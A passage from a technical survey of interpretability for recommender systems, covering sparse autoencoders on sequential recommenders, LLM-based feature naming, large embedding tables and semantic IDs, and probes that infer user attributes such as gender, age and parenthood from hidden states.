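In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) compared features directly with item attributes instead of using a model to name the features. They trained GPTRec and BERT4Rec, each with three blocks and 64-dimensional hidden states, on the film ratings of MovieLens-20M and the listening histories of Music4All. They used 60% of the users in the training data to train the recommender and the other 40% to train the SAE. The SAE had 2,048 features and took as input the output of the first block at every position in the sequence, whereas RecSAE takes one vector per user.

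They used the version of the SAE with a sparsity penalty, and λ, the price of activation, mattered more than any other setting. These are the results for GPTRec on MovieLens when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the output of the first block:

| λ | Active entries | Variance explained | NDCG@10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no SAE | – | – | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 137 | 100% | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 102 | 96% | 0.098 |
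| 0.2 | 29 | 85% | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 68% | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 6% | 0.041 |

The researchers chose λ = 0.1, where the features match genres best and the recommender loses only 2% of its accuracy. But at that setting the SAE uses 102 active entries to describe a hidden state of only 64 numbers, which is far from describing a user as two or three modes. At λ = 0.3, where the SAE is about as sparse as RecSAE, the recommender loses 13% of its accuracy.

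For each genre, they looked for the feature whose activation correlated best with whether the film at that position belonged to the genre. Horror had the highest correlation (0.71), followed by science fiction (0.64) and animation (0.60). The horror feature was active on 89% of horror films. Crime had the lowest correlation (0.29), and drama reached only 0.32, with its best feature active on 37% of dramas. Nearly half the films people watched were labeled dramas, and the label covers such different films that a recommender gains little from representing them all the same way. The average correlation over the 19 genre labels was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best raw dimensions of the hidden state. Both averages were lower for BERT4Rec (0.29 and 0.14) and for GPTRec on the music data (0.32 and 0.16), but their ratio was similar.

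Pop music was an exception, as a raw dimension tracked it much better than any SAE feature did. Klenitskiy and colleagues suggest that pop, as the most popular genre, is strongly represented in the model but is too broad for a sparse dictionary, whose features cover only parts of it. The same problem could affect a search for compulsive use. If a recommender represented heavy or uncontrolled use as one broad direction shared by many kinds of user, an SAE might break it up and a raw dimension might show it more clearly.

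Some features match no genre in the data. One is active on Japanese animation but mostly inactive on other animated films. Others respond to non-English films, films from around 2004 and 2005, or 1980s films of any genre. One feature responds to the *Star Wars* series as a whole. In the 100 sequences that activate it most, 69% of its activation falls on films with "Star Wars" in the title. Separate features respond almost exclusively to Episode I or to Episode IV, which resembles the feature splitting in the synthetic tests.

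The SAE reads the hidden states after a single block, when only one round of attention has added information about the viewer's other films to the embedding of the film at each position. The horror feature may therefore mean "this film is horror" far more than "this viewer likes horror". The correlation can't separate the two, because it compares the activation at each position with the genre of the film there. The researchers report similar results for later layers. They also found that raising or lowering a genre feature changes how much of that genre GPTRec recommends, so at least some of these features affect the output.

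### Finding an audience by name

The features found in the real-data experiments of *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* come closer to describing people, because the SAE's input is a single vector for a user's whole history. Kozaczuk and colleagues trained SASRec and BERT4Rec on MovieLens 1M (6,040 users) and again averaged the final hidden states, producing a 256-dimensional vector for each user. The SAE had 1,024 features, with about 80 active at a time.

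Their test was to find an audience from a description such as "Fans of Quentin Tarantino films". For each feature, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared ten highly active users with ten inactive ones and wrote a name, a description and a confidence score. For each query, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated how relevant each feature's description was. The system then ranked users by a weighted sum of their activations on the relevant features. The test used 32 queries and counted a user as a true fan if they had watched at least three films from a list of matching titles.

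The main baseline was K-Means encoding with the same dictionary size and sparsity. Lift is the share of true fans at the top of the ranking divided by their share of all users. AUROC is the probability that a random fan ranks above a random non-fan, so random ranking would score 0.5. Coverage is the share of fans who get a score above zero.

| Recommender | Method | Lift | AUROC | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
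| SASRec | SAE | 2.53 | 0.692 | 98% |
| SASRec | K-Means encoding | 2.16 | 0.678 | 81% |
| BERT4Rec | SAE | 2.38 | 0.690 | 98% |
| BERT4Rec | K-Means encoding | 2.41 | 0.697 | 85% |
| none | Text embedding of film titles | 1.64 | 0.701 | 100% |

The SAE and K-Means perform similarly on ranking, with no statistically significant differences in lift or AUROC. The SAE has clearly better coverage, which Kozaczuk and colleagues attribute to geometry. Its columns are nearly perpendicular, while the K-Means centres have an average cosine similarity of 0.29 on SASRec, so several centres describe the same part of the space and other parts have none. For people who watch *Jurassic Park* films, the five most typical K-Means features were all variations on comedy, while the SAE's five included a thriller, an action and a science-fiction feature.

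Coverage is a modest advantage, though, because a fan with a tiny score counts as covered and AUROC already penalises a method for leaving fans at zero. The SAE clearly beat PCA and FastICA on both lift and AUROC, which is better evidence that the user vectors contain sparse structure. But if a plain clustering method finds that structure about as well, the result supports the theory of behavioural modes more than it supports using SAEs to find them.

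The definition of a fan was also sometimes too broad. It counted 1,724 of the 6,040 users as fans of classic Japanese samurai cinema, slightly more than the 1,682 fans of classic Disney animation. The most likely explanation for the high samurai count is that the rule matched listed titles anywhere inside a film's title. Kurosawa's *Ran* was on the list, and those three letters also occur in *Dr. Strangelove* and *Young Frankenstein*. Such errors affect every method, so they cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparison between methods.

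The system might have succeeded by matching words, because the naming model saw film titles and the answers also came from film titles. To test this, the researchers searched for 14 groups defined by age, gender and occupation, which no part of the system had seen. The SAE's AUROC was 0.58 on SASRec and 0.60 on BERT4Rec, compared with 0.54 for the text embedding, which had matched the SAE on the film queries. The features contain some information about people beyond the titles they watched, but this method could retrieve little of it.

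### Features built into the recommender

In *SAERec*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026) extract features with an SAE and give them to the recommender as input, rather than following the usual practice of explaining a finished recommender. A language model called P5 turns product reviews into vectors, and the SAE splits these into 16,384 or 32,768 directions, depending on the dataset. The researchers use another language model, Mistral-7B, to summarise the ten words closest to each direction and to discard the direction if the summary isn't a plausible reason for buying something. They call the remaining directions intents, with names such as "Anti-aging and skincare" or "Camping and backpacking equipment".

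For each user, a SASRec-style encoder selects the five intents most similar to its last hidden state, along with five that are common across all users. Extra attention branches then mix both sets into the user's representation. This improved NDCG@10 by 6% to 12% over the best competing model on each of four datasets. The SAE itself seems to matter, because most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers replaced only the SAE with K-Means. On beauty products, the true next item was in the top 20 in 13.3% of cases for the best competitor, 13.5% with K-Means intents and 14.3% with SAE intents.

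*SAERec* provides little evidence about what recommenders learn by themselves, because its features describe what people write in reviews, not what a model infers from behaviour. Its practical appeal for auditors is that some of the recommender's inputs have names from the start. However, the recommender also keeps an ordinary self-attention branch, which could still learn unnamed patterns.

### What the names leave out

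Automatic naming can describe a feature only in terms of the information the naming model receives. In RecSAE, this is the text attached to each item. In the MovieLens study, Claude Sonnet received a summary of each user's history covering volume, eras, genres, style, favourite directors and what the user avoided. The instructions for writing the summary sensibly forbade claims about how fast or on what dates someone watched, because the data don't contain viewing times. Claude Sonnet therefore could not have accurately named a feature for watching faster and faster, even if SASRec had somehow learned one.

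Such a feature would probably drop out of the results. Kozaczuk and colleagues expect features outside the available vocabulary to get low confidence scores, and their system ignores every feature that scores below 0.6. On MovieLens, this removed about a third of the SAE's features but only a tenth of those from K-Means. The filter makes sense for finding Tarantino fans, but someone looking for signs of vulnerability would want to start with the features it removes.

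Part of the SAE's advantage came from the naming step, so the choice of naming model also matters. On a set of Amazon shopping histories, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B rename all the features. Its names were usually close to Claude's, but it gave nearly every feature a confidence of about 0.92, so the confidence filter no longer removed any. With Llama's names, the SAE still led the other methods in average lift, but its AUROC lead over K-Means on product categories shrank from 0.031 to under 0.01.

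A fluent name can also hide what a feature does, as happened with the engagement-volume features in the MovieLens embeddings. The naming model had given each of these features its own name, and nothing in the names gave reason to suspect them. The researchers found them only by comparing each feature's top users with users who had watched as many films but did not activate the feature. Where the two groups' tastes did not differ, the researchers renamed the feature "heavy-watcher engagement axis".

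Comparing features directly with item attributes does not require a naming model, but it covers fewer kinds of features. Klenitskiy and colleagues based their average genre correlation on at most 19 of the 2,048 features, the best one for each genre. They inspected others by hand and found that a substantial proportion made sense, but gave no count. A feature for a viewer's mood or loss of control would not affect any score in the study, because it would have no matching attribute.

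The small size of the models and catalogues is another limit. The recommenders' hidden states have 64 or 256 dimensions, and the models whose depth is reported have two or three blocks. RecSAE's grocery and film catalogues each have fewer than 9,000 items. A film recommender this small may have no capacity left for rare patterns of behaviour.

### Are raw neurons a fair comparison?

Research on language models in late 2026 cast some doubt on a main argument for using SAEs on recommenders, that their features are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. In an essay published on 15 October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the individual neurons of language models are far more readable than researchers had believed. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative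 activations as separate poles, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in an older model, GPT-2 XL, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. In 2023, Cammarata had managed to interpret 1.7% of that model's neurons. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

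The size and meaning of the change are in dispute. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of his examples still mix concepts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work an important update but warns that the 1.7% before the change and the 90% after it are not directly comparable.

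These findings don't directly contradict the recommender studies, because the two use "neuron" to mean different things. Cammarata's neurons are the intermediate units of the feed-forward network. A nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which encourages concepts to line up with single units during training. Klenitskiy and colleagues use "neurons" for the 64 numbers of the hidden state after the first block, and RecSAE's baseline is the 64 numbers of the user vector. Apart from layer normalisation, one could rotate either space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get the same recommendations, so there is little reason to expect a concept to lie along any one axis. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes Nanda as saying that a model can have a perfectly readable set of directions that isn't the standard one, and that its single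 units will then look mixed even without superposition.

A rough calculation suggests that this baseline, the raw dimensions of the hidden states, is no better than a set of random directions. A supervised probe for genre on the same hidden states reaches an average correlation of 0.7. Among 64 random directions in a space of 64 dimensions, the one closest to the probe's direction typically has a cosine of about 0.28 with it. If the dimensions vary equally and independently, that direction's correlation with the genre should be about 0.7 × 0.28 = 0.20, which is what the raw dimensions scored.

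By the same reasoning, the closest of 2,048 random directions has a cosine of about 0.41, which gives a correlation of about 0.29. The SAE's correlation of 0.44 is well above that, so the SAE has probably learned real structure. But more than a third of its lead over the raw dimensions could come from having 32 times as many candidates. Klenitskiy and colleagues could have measured this effect directly with a dictionary of random directions, the kind of control that Korznikov and colleagues recommend for language models.

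None of these studies examined the recommenders' feed-forward neurons, which would be the fair comparison with Cammarata's. Those neurons may be less readable than a large language model's, since the larger and newer model does better in Cammarata's figures and a small recommender has far fewer neurons to represent its concepts. One person could check this by hand in a SASRec with three blocks and a hidden size of 64, which has only 192 such neurons. An SAE whose features were no more readable than those neurons would be hard to justify on a model of that size.

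## Embedding tables, item codes and production scale

SAE studies so far have used recommenders with small catalogues and hidden states of at most 256 dimensions. On a large platform, the catalogue can contain billions of items, and most of the model's parameters are in its embedding tables rather than its transformer.

### More rows than a vocabulary

A language model also starts with an embedding table, but its rows stand for a fixed list of word fragments. Zhai and colleagues put such vocabularies at around 100,000 entries, while a recommender's vocabulary can have billions of entries and changes constantly. According to *Two-dimensional Sparse Parallelism for Large Scale Deep Learning Recommendation Model Training* (2025), the largest model in one of Meta's advertising frameworks has up to 3.2 trillion parameters, with over 98% of them in embedding tables.

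Pinterest has published enough detail to work out the size of one set of tables. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PinFM*, describe a transformer that Pinterest pretrains on two years of user activity. To represent an item, it looks up 32 numbers in each of eight tables and joins them into a vector of 256. Each table has 80 million rows, and each number takes two bytes:

8 tables × 80,000,000 rows × 32 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 41 GB

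That is about 20.5 billion parameters. Pinterest then compresses the numbers to four bits each, which shrinks the tables to 31% of their original size and shifts the vectors by about 8% of their length. The recommendations barely changed, but a researcher who wants to describe the deployed model should still train an SAE on the compressed vectors.

Pinterest's advertising models have larger embedding tables, with about 450 million rows split across eight GPUs, according to *Multi-Faceted Large Embedding Tables for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025). *Multi-Probe Zero Collision Hash (MPZCH)* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta video-ranking model with a table of four billion rows for its roughly three billion monthly users.

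Unlike SASRec, Meta's ranking model stores a vector for each user, which training keeps adjusting. If that vector came to reflect a person's loss of control, a search for user vulnerability that used an SAE on hidden states computed from recent history could miss it.

### When identifiers share a row

Many systems have too many identifiers to store a row for each. They use a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any identifier into a row number, and identifiers with the same number share one vector. Zhao and colleagues tested Meta's usual hash on 150 million user identifiers and found a collision rate of 30%, even though the table had 200 million rows.

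That rate appears to count only the users left over after each occupied row is assigned to one user, since it matches the formula for that count under random hashing. If so, the proportion of users who share a row with at least one other user is higher, at 1 − e^(−150/200), or about 53%. In such a table, a typical user's stored vector partly describes someone else, and no SAE can determine which traits belong to which user.

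Meta's newer method checks the following rows until it finds the identifier's own row or an empty one. With up to 256 checks, it eliminated collisions in the same table. Other companies give each identifier several rows, so that two items rarely share all of them. *JourneyFormer* (2026) describes an extreme version at Airbnb, where listings, hosts and map locations share one table of 16 million entries, each holding a single number. Six entries represent a listing, and the estimated chance of a collision in all six is about 0.03%. An individual entry has no meaning of its own, so an SAE would have to take the assembled vector as its input. *TGR* (2026) reports that double hashing halved the size of Tencent's tables and that storing numbers in eight bits saved a further 70% or so.

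### Most items are rare and many are new

Item frequencies are extremely uneven. *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed Meta advertising data in which the top 0.1% of items received 25% of all impressions and the bottom 94.4% received the same share. After six days, half of the items had left the system and as many new ones had entered.

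With ordinary hashing, a new advert starts with whatever vector an unrelated, retired advert left in its row. Meta's newer method resets the row before reassigning it. In a video retrieval model based on HSTU, a new post can take the row of one that has not appeared in the training data for 24 hours. In plots, video embeddings jumped erratically between model versions before the change and moved smoothly afterwards. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jumps to collisions, which is plausible, although the evidence is a visual comparison.

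Even without collisions, a new item's row contains little information. When Pinterest added PinFM to its home feed ranking without special treatment of new items, a measure of how often users saved the top three recommendations fell by 24% for items less than a week old. Three changes turned this into a 12% gain: training with random identifiers for some candidate items, relying less on PinFM's output for new items, and adding an embedding from another model. An SAE trained on raw rows would therefore use much of its capacity on barely trained vectors.

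### Reconstructing scores as well as vectors

Two studies have trained SAEs directly on embeddings. Their item vectors serve the same purpose as those SASRec uses to score candidates, although neither study used a sequential recommender.

An ordinary SAE treats reconstruction errors of the same size alike, even though they can change a recommender's scores by different amounts. Suppose a user's vector is (3, 0) and an item's is (1, 1), so their dot product, the item's score, is 3. Reconstructing the item as (1, 0.5) or (0.5, 1) gives the same squared error of 0.25, but the first leaves the score at 3 and the second cuts it to 1.5.

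Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, therefore added the error in the score to the training loss:

L = α‖e − ẽ‖² + β · mean (ŷ − ỹ)² + sparsity penalty

Here e is a user or item embedding and ẽ its reconstruction. The recommender scores a user–item pair as ŷ from the original embeddings and ỹ from the reconstructed ones, and the mean is over a random sample of pairs. During training, the gradient of the score error passes back through the frozen recommender and updates only the SAE. The sparsity penalty combines the usual penalty on activation with a term that pulls each entry's average activation towards a low target, so that no entry becomes permanently inactive.

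The experiments used MovieLens 1M and Last.FM listening data. The recommenders were matrix factorisation, which scores a user-item pair by dot product, and neural collaborative filtering (NCF), which uses a small neural network instead. GPT-4.5 named each SAE entry from the items that activated it most strongly. The table gives the share of those items that had the matching label in the dataset.

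| Entry | Matrix factorisation, top 10 | Matrix factorisation, top 50 | NCF, top 10 | NCF, top 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horror films | 100% | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Comedy films | 100% | 100% | 90% | 66% |
| Drama films | 100% | 98% | 80% | 65% |
| Crime films | 80% | 52% | 50% | 48% |
| Metal music | 100% | 92% | 100% | 82% |
| Country music | 100% | 56% | 100% | 40% |

Every model also had an entry for popularity. In matrix factorisation on MovieLens, the top 50 films for this entry had an average popularity rank in about the top 6%. The entry resembles the engagement-volume features in user embeddings, since it tracks how much people watch a film rather than what kind of film it is.

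The score term worked as Arviv and colleagues intended. Without it, the top 30 recommendations from reconstructed embeddings agreed poorly with the originals. Raising β improved the agreement until it levelled off, but the entries were most coherent at intermediate values. The term addresses a weakness of RecSAE, whose reconstructions made SASRec less accurate. However, a pattern that affects few users will appear in few of the sampled pairs, so the term does little to make the SAE preserve it.

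The results provide less evidence about superposition, because the dictionaries are too small to list many more concepts than there are dimensions. The MovieLens dictionary has 22 entries for 20-dimensional embeddings, and the Last.FM dictionary has 70 entries for 100-dimensional embeddings. The purity results show that readable directions exist, but they don't show that an SAE is the best way to find them, because they include no comparison with raw dimensions or K-Means.

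Arviv and colleagues also edited the embeddings. Raising one entry in Bob Dylan's vector moved him into the top 30 for people who mainly listened to metal, contemporary pop or electronic music. In a dot-product model with a linear decoder, this edit must raise his score for every user whose vector points along that entry's column. The result confirms which listeners the column points towards and shows how easily a platform could use such a dictionary to push an item at a chosen audience.

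### Does a nested dictionary help?

A Matryoshka SAE is designed to prevent splitting and absorption by training several nested dictionaries. If the first five entries have to reconstruct every film without help from the rest, a general horror entry among them has to stay active for zombie films, even when a later entry covers those specifically. Arviv and colleagues also used this design. It made little difference on MovieLens, but on Last.FM the early entries covered broad audiences and the later ones niches such as Nordic melodic death metal.

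Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, applied a nested SAE to a matrix factorisation model of Amazon Fashion, with about 182,000 products and embeddings of 20 numbers. The SAE's dictionary had 50 entries. The first 5 had to reconstruct the embeddings on their own, as did the first 10, the first 15 and so on up to the full 50. The reconstructions preserved the recommender's behaviour about as well as those from a plain SAE of the same size. The probability that the recommender ranked a product the user had chosen above one they had not was 0.775 with the nested SAE's reconstructions and 0.769 with the plain SAE's.

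So nesting did no visible harm, but the experiment does not establish that it had the intended benefit, because Alfasi and colleagues measured neither splitting nor absorption. They point instead to a progression from general entries to specific ones. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the first 22 entries broad names such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", which would fit almost anything in a fashion catalogue, and gave the last 14 more specific names. Part of that progression may come from the prompt, which required a more specific name whenever a name resembled an earlier one. Embedding similarity is better evidence for the progression because it does not depend on the names. The products that activated later entries had more similar embeddings.

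Six entries responded to women's clothing. Multiplying their activations by 1.5 raised the share of women's products in 50 users' recommendations from 53% to 54%, and halving them lowered it to 52%. Both changes were in the expected direction, but they were small and weren't compared with the effect of changing six random entries, so they are weak evidence that these entries have much control over recommendations.

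### Building a semantic ID

Semantic IDs avoid the need for a separate row per item. A content model first turns an item's text, images or video into a vector z. Residual quantisation then approximates z in steps. At each level it picks the closest vector from a short list, called a codebook, and passes on what is left over:

c_l = the code whose vector v is closest to r_l, and r_(l+1) = r_l − v, starting from r₁ = z

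Zheng and colleagues give the example of an advert whose codes stand for food, then pizza, then the English language. With invented numbers, let z = (4.6, 2.7).

1. The closest vector in the first codebook is code 1, (4, 2), for food. The remainder is (0.6, 0.7).
2. The closest vector in the second is code 2, (0.5, 0.5), for pizza. The remainder is (0.1, 0.2).
3. The closest vector in the third is code 0, (0.1, 0.1), for English. The remainder is (0, 0.1).

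The semantic ID is (1, 2, 0), and the three vectors add up to (4.6, 2.6), close to the original. An Italian pizza advert at (4.3, 2.6) would have the same first two codes and a remainder of (−0.2, 0.1), so it would get a different third code.

Three codebooks of 2,048 entries contain 6,144 codes but allow about 8.6 billion combinations. A researcher could inspect every code, which would be impractical for a table with a billion rows. The codes also stay the same as items are added and removed. When Meta entered copies of the same advert under different identifiers, its ranking model gave them different predictions. Adding six semantic-ID features reduced the average difference by 43%.

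The meaning of a code still depends on the codes before it. Code 2 at the second level may mean pizza after "food" and something else after "travel". In Zheng and colleagues' tests, giving a row to each prefix, such as (1) and (1, 2), improved Meta's model about five times as much as giving rows only to complete three-code strings. Prefixes are therefore probably the better parts of a semantic ID for researchers to name. At Meta's scale, prefixes still require hashing because the possible prefixes far outnumber the roughly 50 million rows available.

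The standard design also groups items into codes before the recommender learns from behaviour. The recommender can then learn how to use each code, but it can't regroup the items. Suppose people who struggle to stop gambling watch one kind of poker video and casual fans watch another. If both kinds of video have the same complete code, a model whose only item input is the code can't distinguish them, and no SAE will recover the difference. Some newer designs use behaviour to build the codes, which partly removes this limit.

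### What the codes keep and lose

*Understanding Semantic IDs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of building codes on three Amazon catalogues. On average, the codes recovered only 32% of the ten products closest to each product in the original content space. Other nearby products usually replaced the missing ones, so the codes kept the broad organisation but lost fine detail. The first two codes kept similar products together, while the third mostly told products apart. Researchers interpreting the third code may therefore read a theme into what is only a label.

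Exact codes are also partly arbitrary. Wang, Li and colleagues reordered the fields of product descriptions, for example by moving the title before the description, without changing any words. The content model still recognised nearly every product, but 38% of the complete codes changed. This figure ranged from 14% to 74% depending on the method and the catalogue.

Items do not always have unique codes, either. In *SIDScope*, Ding, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on the same catalogue of beauty products and found that 20.5%, 7% and under 0.1% of products shared a complete code with another. *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026) reports that 98% of creators in a large catalogue shared a code when the codebooks were smallest, and 43% when they were largest. Giving each creator a unique token instead raised the share of correct creators in the top ten from 27% to 34%.

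Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* that the ranking of methods for building item codes changed between datasets, and that evenly used codebooks did not reliably give better recommendations. One family of codes recovered more of an item's neighbours, while another better preserved the order of the closest ones. A finding about one platform's codes may therefore not hold for another's. Liu, Collins and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs from a Model-scaling View* that accuracy soon stopped improving as they enlarged each part of the system, and they identify the limited information in the codes as a fundamental bottleneck.

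Rare items are the most likely to be dropped during generation. At each step, a generative recommender usually keeps only the most probable code prefixes, a procedure called beam search. In *Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that when the true next item was among the least frequent 80% of the catalogue, a beam search that kept 50 prefixes retained it in only 5–12% of cases. Nearly all such items shared their first code with a popular item, so a researcher can't promote them by raising that code's probability alone. When Huang and colleagues added 25 rare candidates per user, the model still ranked almost none of the correct items this added in its top ten.

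This complicates steering experiments on such models. Increasing a suspected gambling feature might make a rare gambling video ten times as probable, but the video would still not appear in the list if the search dropped the prefix of its code. Researchers should measure the probability of the item's full code as well as the final recommendations.

### Rare items, retraining and separate models

The largest catalogue in any of these SAE studies has about 182,000 products. Scaling to hundreds of millions of rows raises a sampling problem that none of them faced. Sampling items in proportion to traffic, if it is distributed as in Meta's advertising data, would draw a quarter of the SAE's training examples from 0.1% of the items. Sampling every row equally would draw about 94% of the examples from items with few impressions and poorly trained vectors. SAEs in synthetic tests mostly recovered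 the frequent features, so neither method looks promising for finding a pattern that occurs only among rare items and few users.

It is also unknown how long an SAE's dictionary stays valid as the recommender changes. Meta sends changed rows to some of its live models every few minutes. Retraining from scratch could be more disruptive, because a new model might make the same recommendations with all its vectors rotated, which would make the old SAE useless. A simple test would be to apply one week's SAE to the next week's vectors and check the reconstruction error and the top items for each feature. None of the SAE studies on recommenders described so far reports such a test.

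Semantic IDs reduce turnover, but updating them causes a similar problem. Ding and colleagues examined an update that assigned codes to items that had none. The existing recommender never retrieved these items correctly until further training adapted it to the new codes. After such an update, a researcher would have to check both what the codes mean and whether the model has learned to use them.

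Finally, a platform's recommendations usually come from several models. A retrieval model picks candidates from the whole catalogue, a ranking model scores them, and a re-ranking step may reorder them, for instance to add variety. At Meta, the HSTU-based video retrieval model is separate from the late-stage ranking model, which predicts 17 outcomes, including sharing, skipping and viewing time. A feature for compulsive use might exist only in the ranking model, which is trained on viewing time, in which case an SAE on the retrieval model would miss it.

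Even a shared component can behave differently in each product that uses it. Pinterest fine-tunes PinFM separately for its home feed and for related items. On the home feed, PinFM improved the measure of saves by 3.76% with fine-tuning and by only 0.10% without it, so a dictionary trained on the original model may describe neither deployed version well. *MTFM* (Song, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, where one model trains on data from several services but each service runs only its own part.

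Generative recommenders could simplify the analysis by combining retrieval and ranking in one model. However, Huang and colleagues' remedy for rare items adds candidates from a table that counts how often people consume items together, and ranks them using the same kind of counts. An SAE on the transformer would not explain that table's effects. In any multi-stage system, the ranker can show only items that retrieval supplies, and it can undo retrieval's promotion of an item. To establish that a feature changes what a person sees, researchers have to alter it in the model where they found it and measure the final feed.

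## Probes for what hidden states reveal about users

If a researcher already knows which property to look for, such as whether users have children, a probe can test for it directly.

### Building a probe for parenthood

For example, a SASRec model of film viewing might have three blocks and 64-dimensional hidden states, and 10,000 of its users might have answered a question about children.

The researcher first has to choose which vector to probe. The natural choice is the final user vector, which *Cross-Representation Knowledge Transfer for Improved Sequential Recommendations* (2026) also uses to represent the user's current state in SASRec and BERT4Rec. But a property can be easier to read elsewhere in the network. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compared linear probes throughout vision and language models and found that choosing both the layer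 and the component within it improved accuracy substantially more than choosing only the layer. In a model with three blocks, a researcher can try every location. The best of a dozen probes will score well partly by luck, so the choice needs a separate set of validation users.

Labels usually come from registration forms or surveys. Some answers will be false, and a probe that works on people who answer may fail on those who don't, because the two groups may differ.

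Next, the researcher splits the data by user, so that each user's hidden states are all in the training set or all in the test set. A history of 200 films yields 200 hidden states, and if these were divided between the two sets, the probe could score well by identifying the user. For a probe of film genre, the researcher also keeps some films out of training. Otherwise the probe can partly memorise which films are horror, because a film like *Alien* appears in many users' histories.

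The probe is a logistic regression on the 64 numbers, and plain accuracy can overstate how well it performs. If 72% of users are men, a classifier that always predicts "man" is right 72% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each group, is 50%.

To check for leaks, the researcher shuffles the labels among users and fits the probe again. The shuffled version should do no better than guessing on new users. If it does better, the split is probably faulty. For genre, each film should instead get one random label that it keeps wherever it appears. The score then measures how much the probe can achieve by memorising films.

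### What simple counts already predict

A sound probe can pass all these checks and still reveal little about the recommender. SASRec computes h from the history alone, so h cannot contain more information about parenthood than the history does:

I(y; h) ≤ I(y; history)

Here y is the label, and I measures how much information one quantity carries about another. A probe that identifies parents may only be detecting the share of children's films they watched. The researcher should therefore train another classifier on simple counts, such as the number of films watched and the share of each genre, and calculate

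gain = score(counts and h) − score(counts)

If the gain is near zero, the probe provides no evidence that the recommender represents parenthood as anything more than those counts. This control matters most in a search for compulsive use, where a probe is most likely to detect viewing volume instead, and shuffling the labels would not reveal that error.

In the closest published comparison, *Event sequence metric learning*, Babaev, Kireev and colleagues (2020) trained a network on bank card transactions to give similar vectors to different parts of the same customer's history. They then predicted each customer's gender and age group (one of four) from these vectors alone, from nearly 1,000 hand-made features such as average spending on hotels, and from both together. Every prediction used boosted decision trees, which are more flexible than a linear probe.

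| Input | Age group (accuracy) | Gender (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-made features | 0.626 | 0.875 |
| Learned vectors | 0.639 | 0.872 |
| Both | 0.643 | 0.882 |

The gain is 0.017 for age and 0.007 for gender. Both are probably real, given the reported margins of error, but small. From the middle row alone, a reader might conclude that the network had learned something about gender that was hard to get from the raw data.

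In *Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery*, Sakhno, Sergeev and colleagues (2026) measured how well they could reconstruct simple features from three kinds of transaction embedding. One of their networks learned by predicting the next event, much as a sequential recommender does. Its embeddings gave an R² of 0.94 for measures of activity (1 would be perfect), but only 0.33 for amounts and 0.27 for spending categories. A network trained like Babaev's preserved categories much better (0.82) and activity nearly as well (0.90).

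These are recurrent networks trained on bank data, so the figures may not apply to a film recommender. But these results make it plausible that engagement volume is among the easiest things to read from a model trained to predict what comes next.

### Age, gender and life stage

Privacy researchers call this kind of probing attribute inference, and were doing it before transformers reached recommender systems. *Recommending with an Agenda* (2013) describes how a recommender could infer a private attribute from ratings alone. It could reach a confident answer sooner by choosing which items to ask a user to rate, without making its recommendations worse. *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (2018) found demographic information in the user vectors of a standard recommender. In its data, the baseline of always guessing the most common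 answer is right 71.7% of the time for gender and 34.7% for seven age groups.

The largest of these studies, and the closest to the parenthood example, is *Parameter-Efficient Transfer from Sequential Behaviors for User Modeling and Recommendation* (2020), which used news and video histories from the Chinese company Tencent. The researchers trained a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring items through fixed filters instead of attention, on up to 100 recent interactions per user. They then froze the network and fitted a linear classifier to its final vector. More than a million users had labels for each attribute. One attribute, life status, had six categories, including single, married, pregnancy and parenting.

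| Attribute | Most common label | Linear classifier on frozen model | Network trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 72.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Age, eight groups | 39.2% | 67.9% | 70.3% |
| Life status, six groups | 44.6% | 60.6% | 59.6% |

The frozen model was trained only to predict interactions, yet a linear probe could predict a good deal about users' lives from its vectors. The life-status result is the most relevant here because pregnancy and new parenthood can be vulnerable times. The last column shows that a similar network trained to predict each attribute directly from the raw histories, with no recommender training, did about as well. The information was therefore already in the histories, and the recommender kept it in a form that a linear probe could extract.

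More recent results show that how well user attributes can be inferred from user vectors depends on the dataset. In *RAID*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to infer attributes from the user vectors of three recommenders, none of them transformers. On MovieLens 1M, it reached a balanced accuracy of 70–75% for gender, where guessing gives 50%, and 57–62% for three age groups, where guessing gives 33%. On a music dataset, it reached 62–68% for gender but was at chance for age on all three models.

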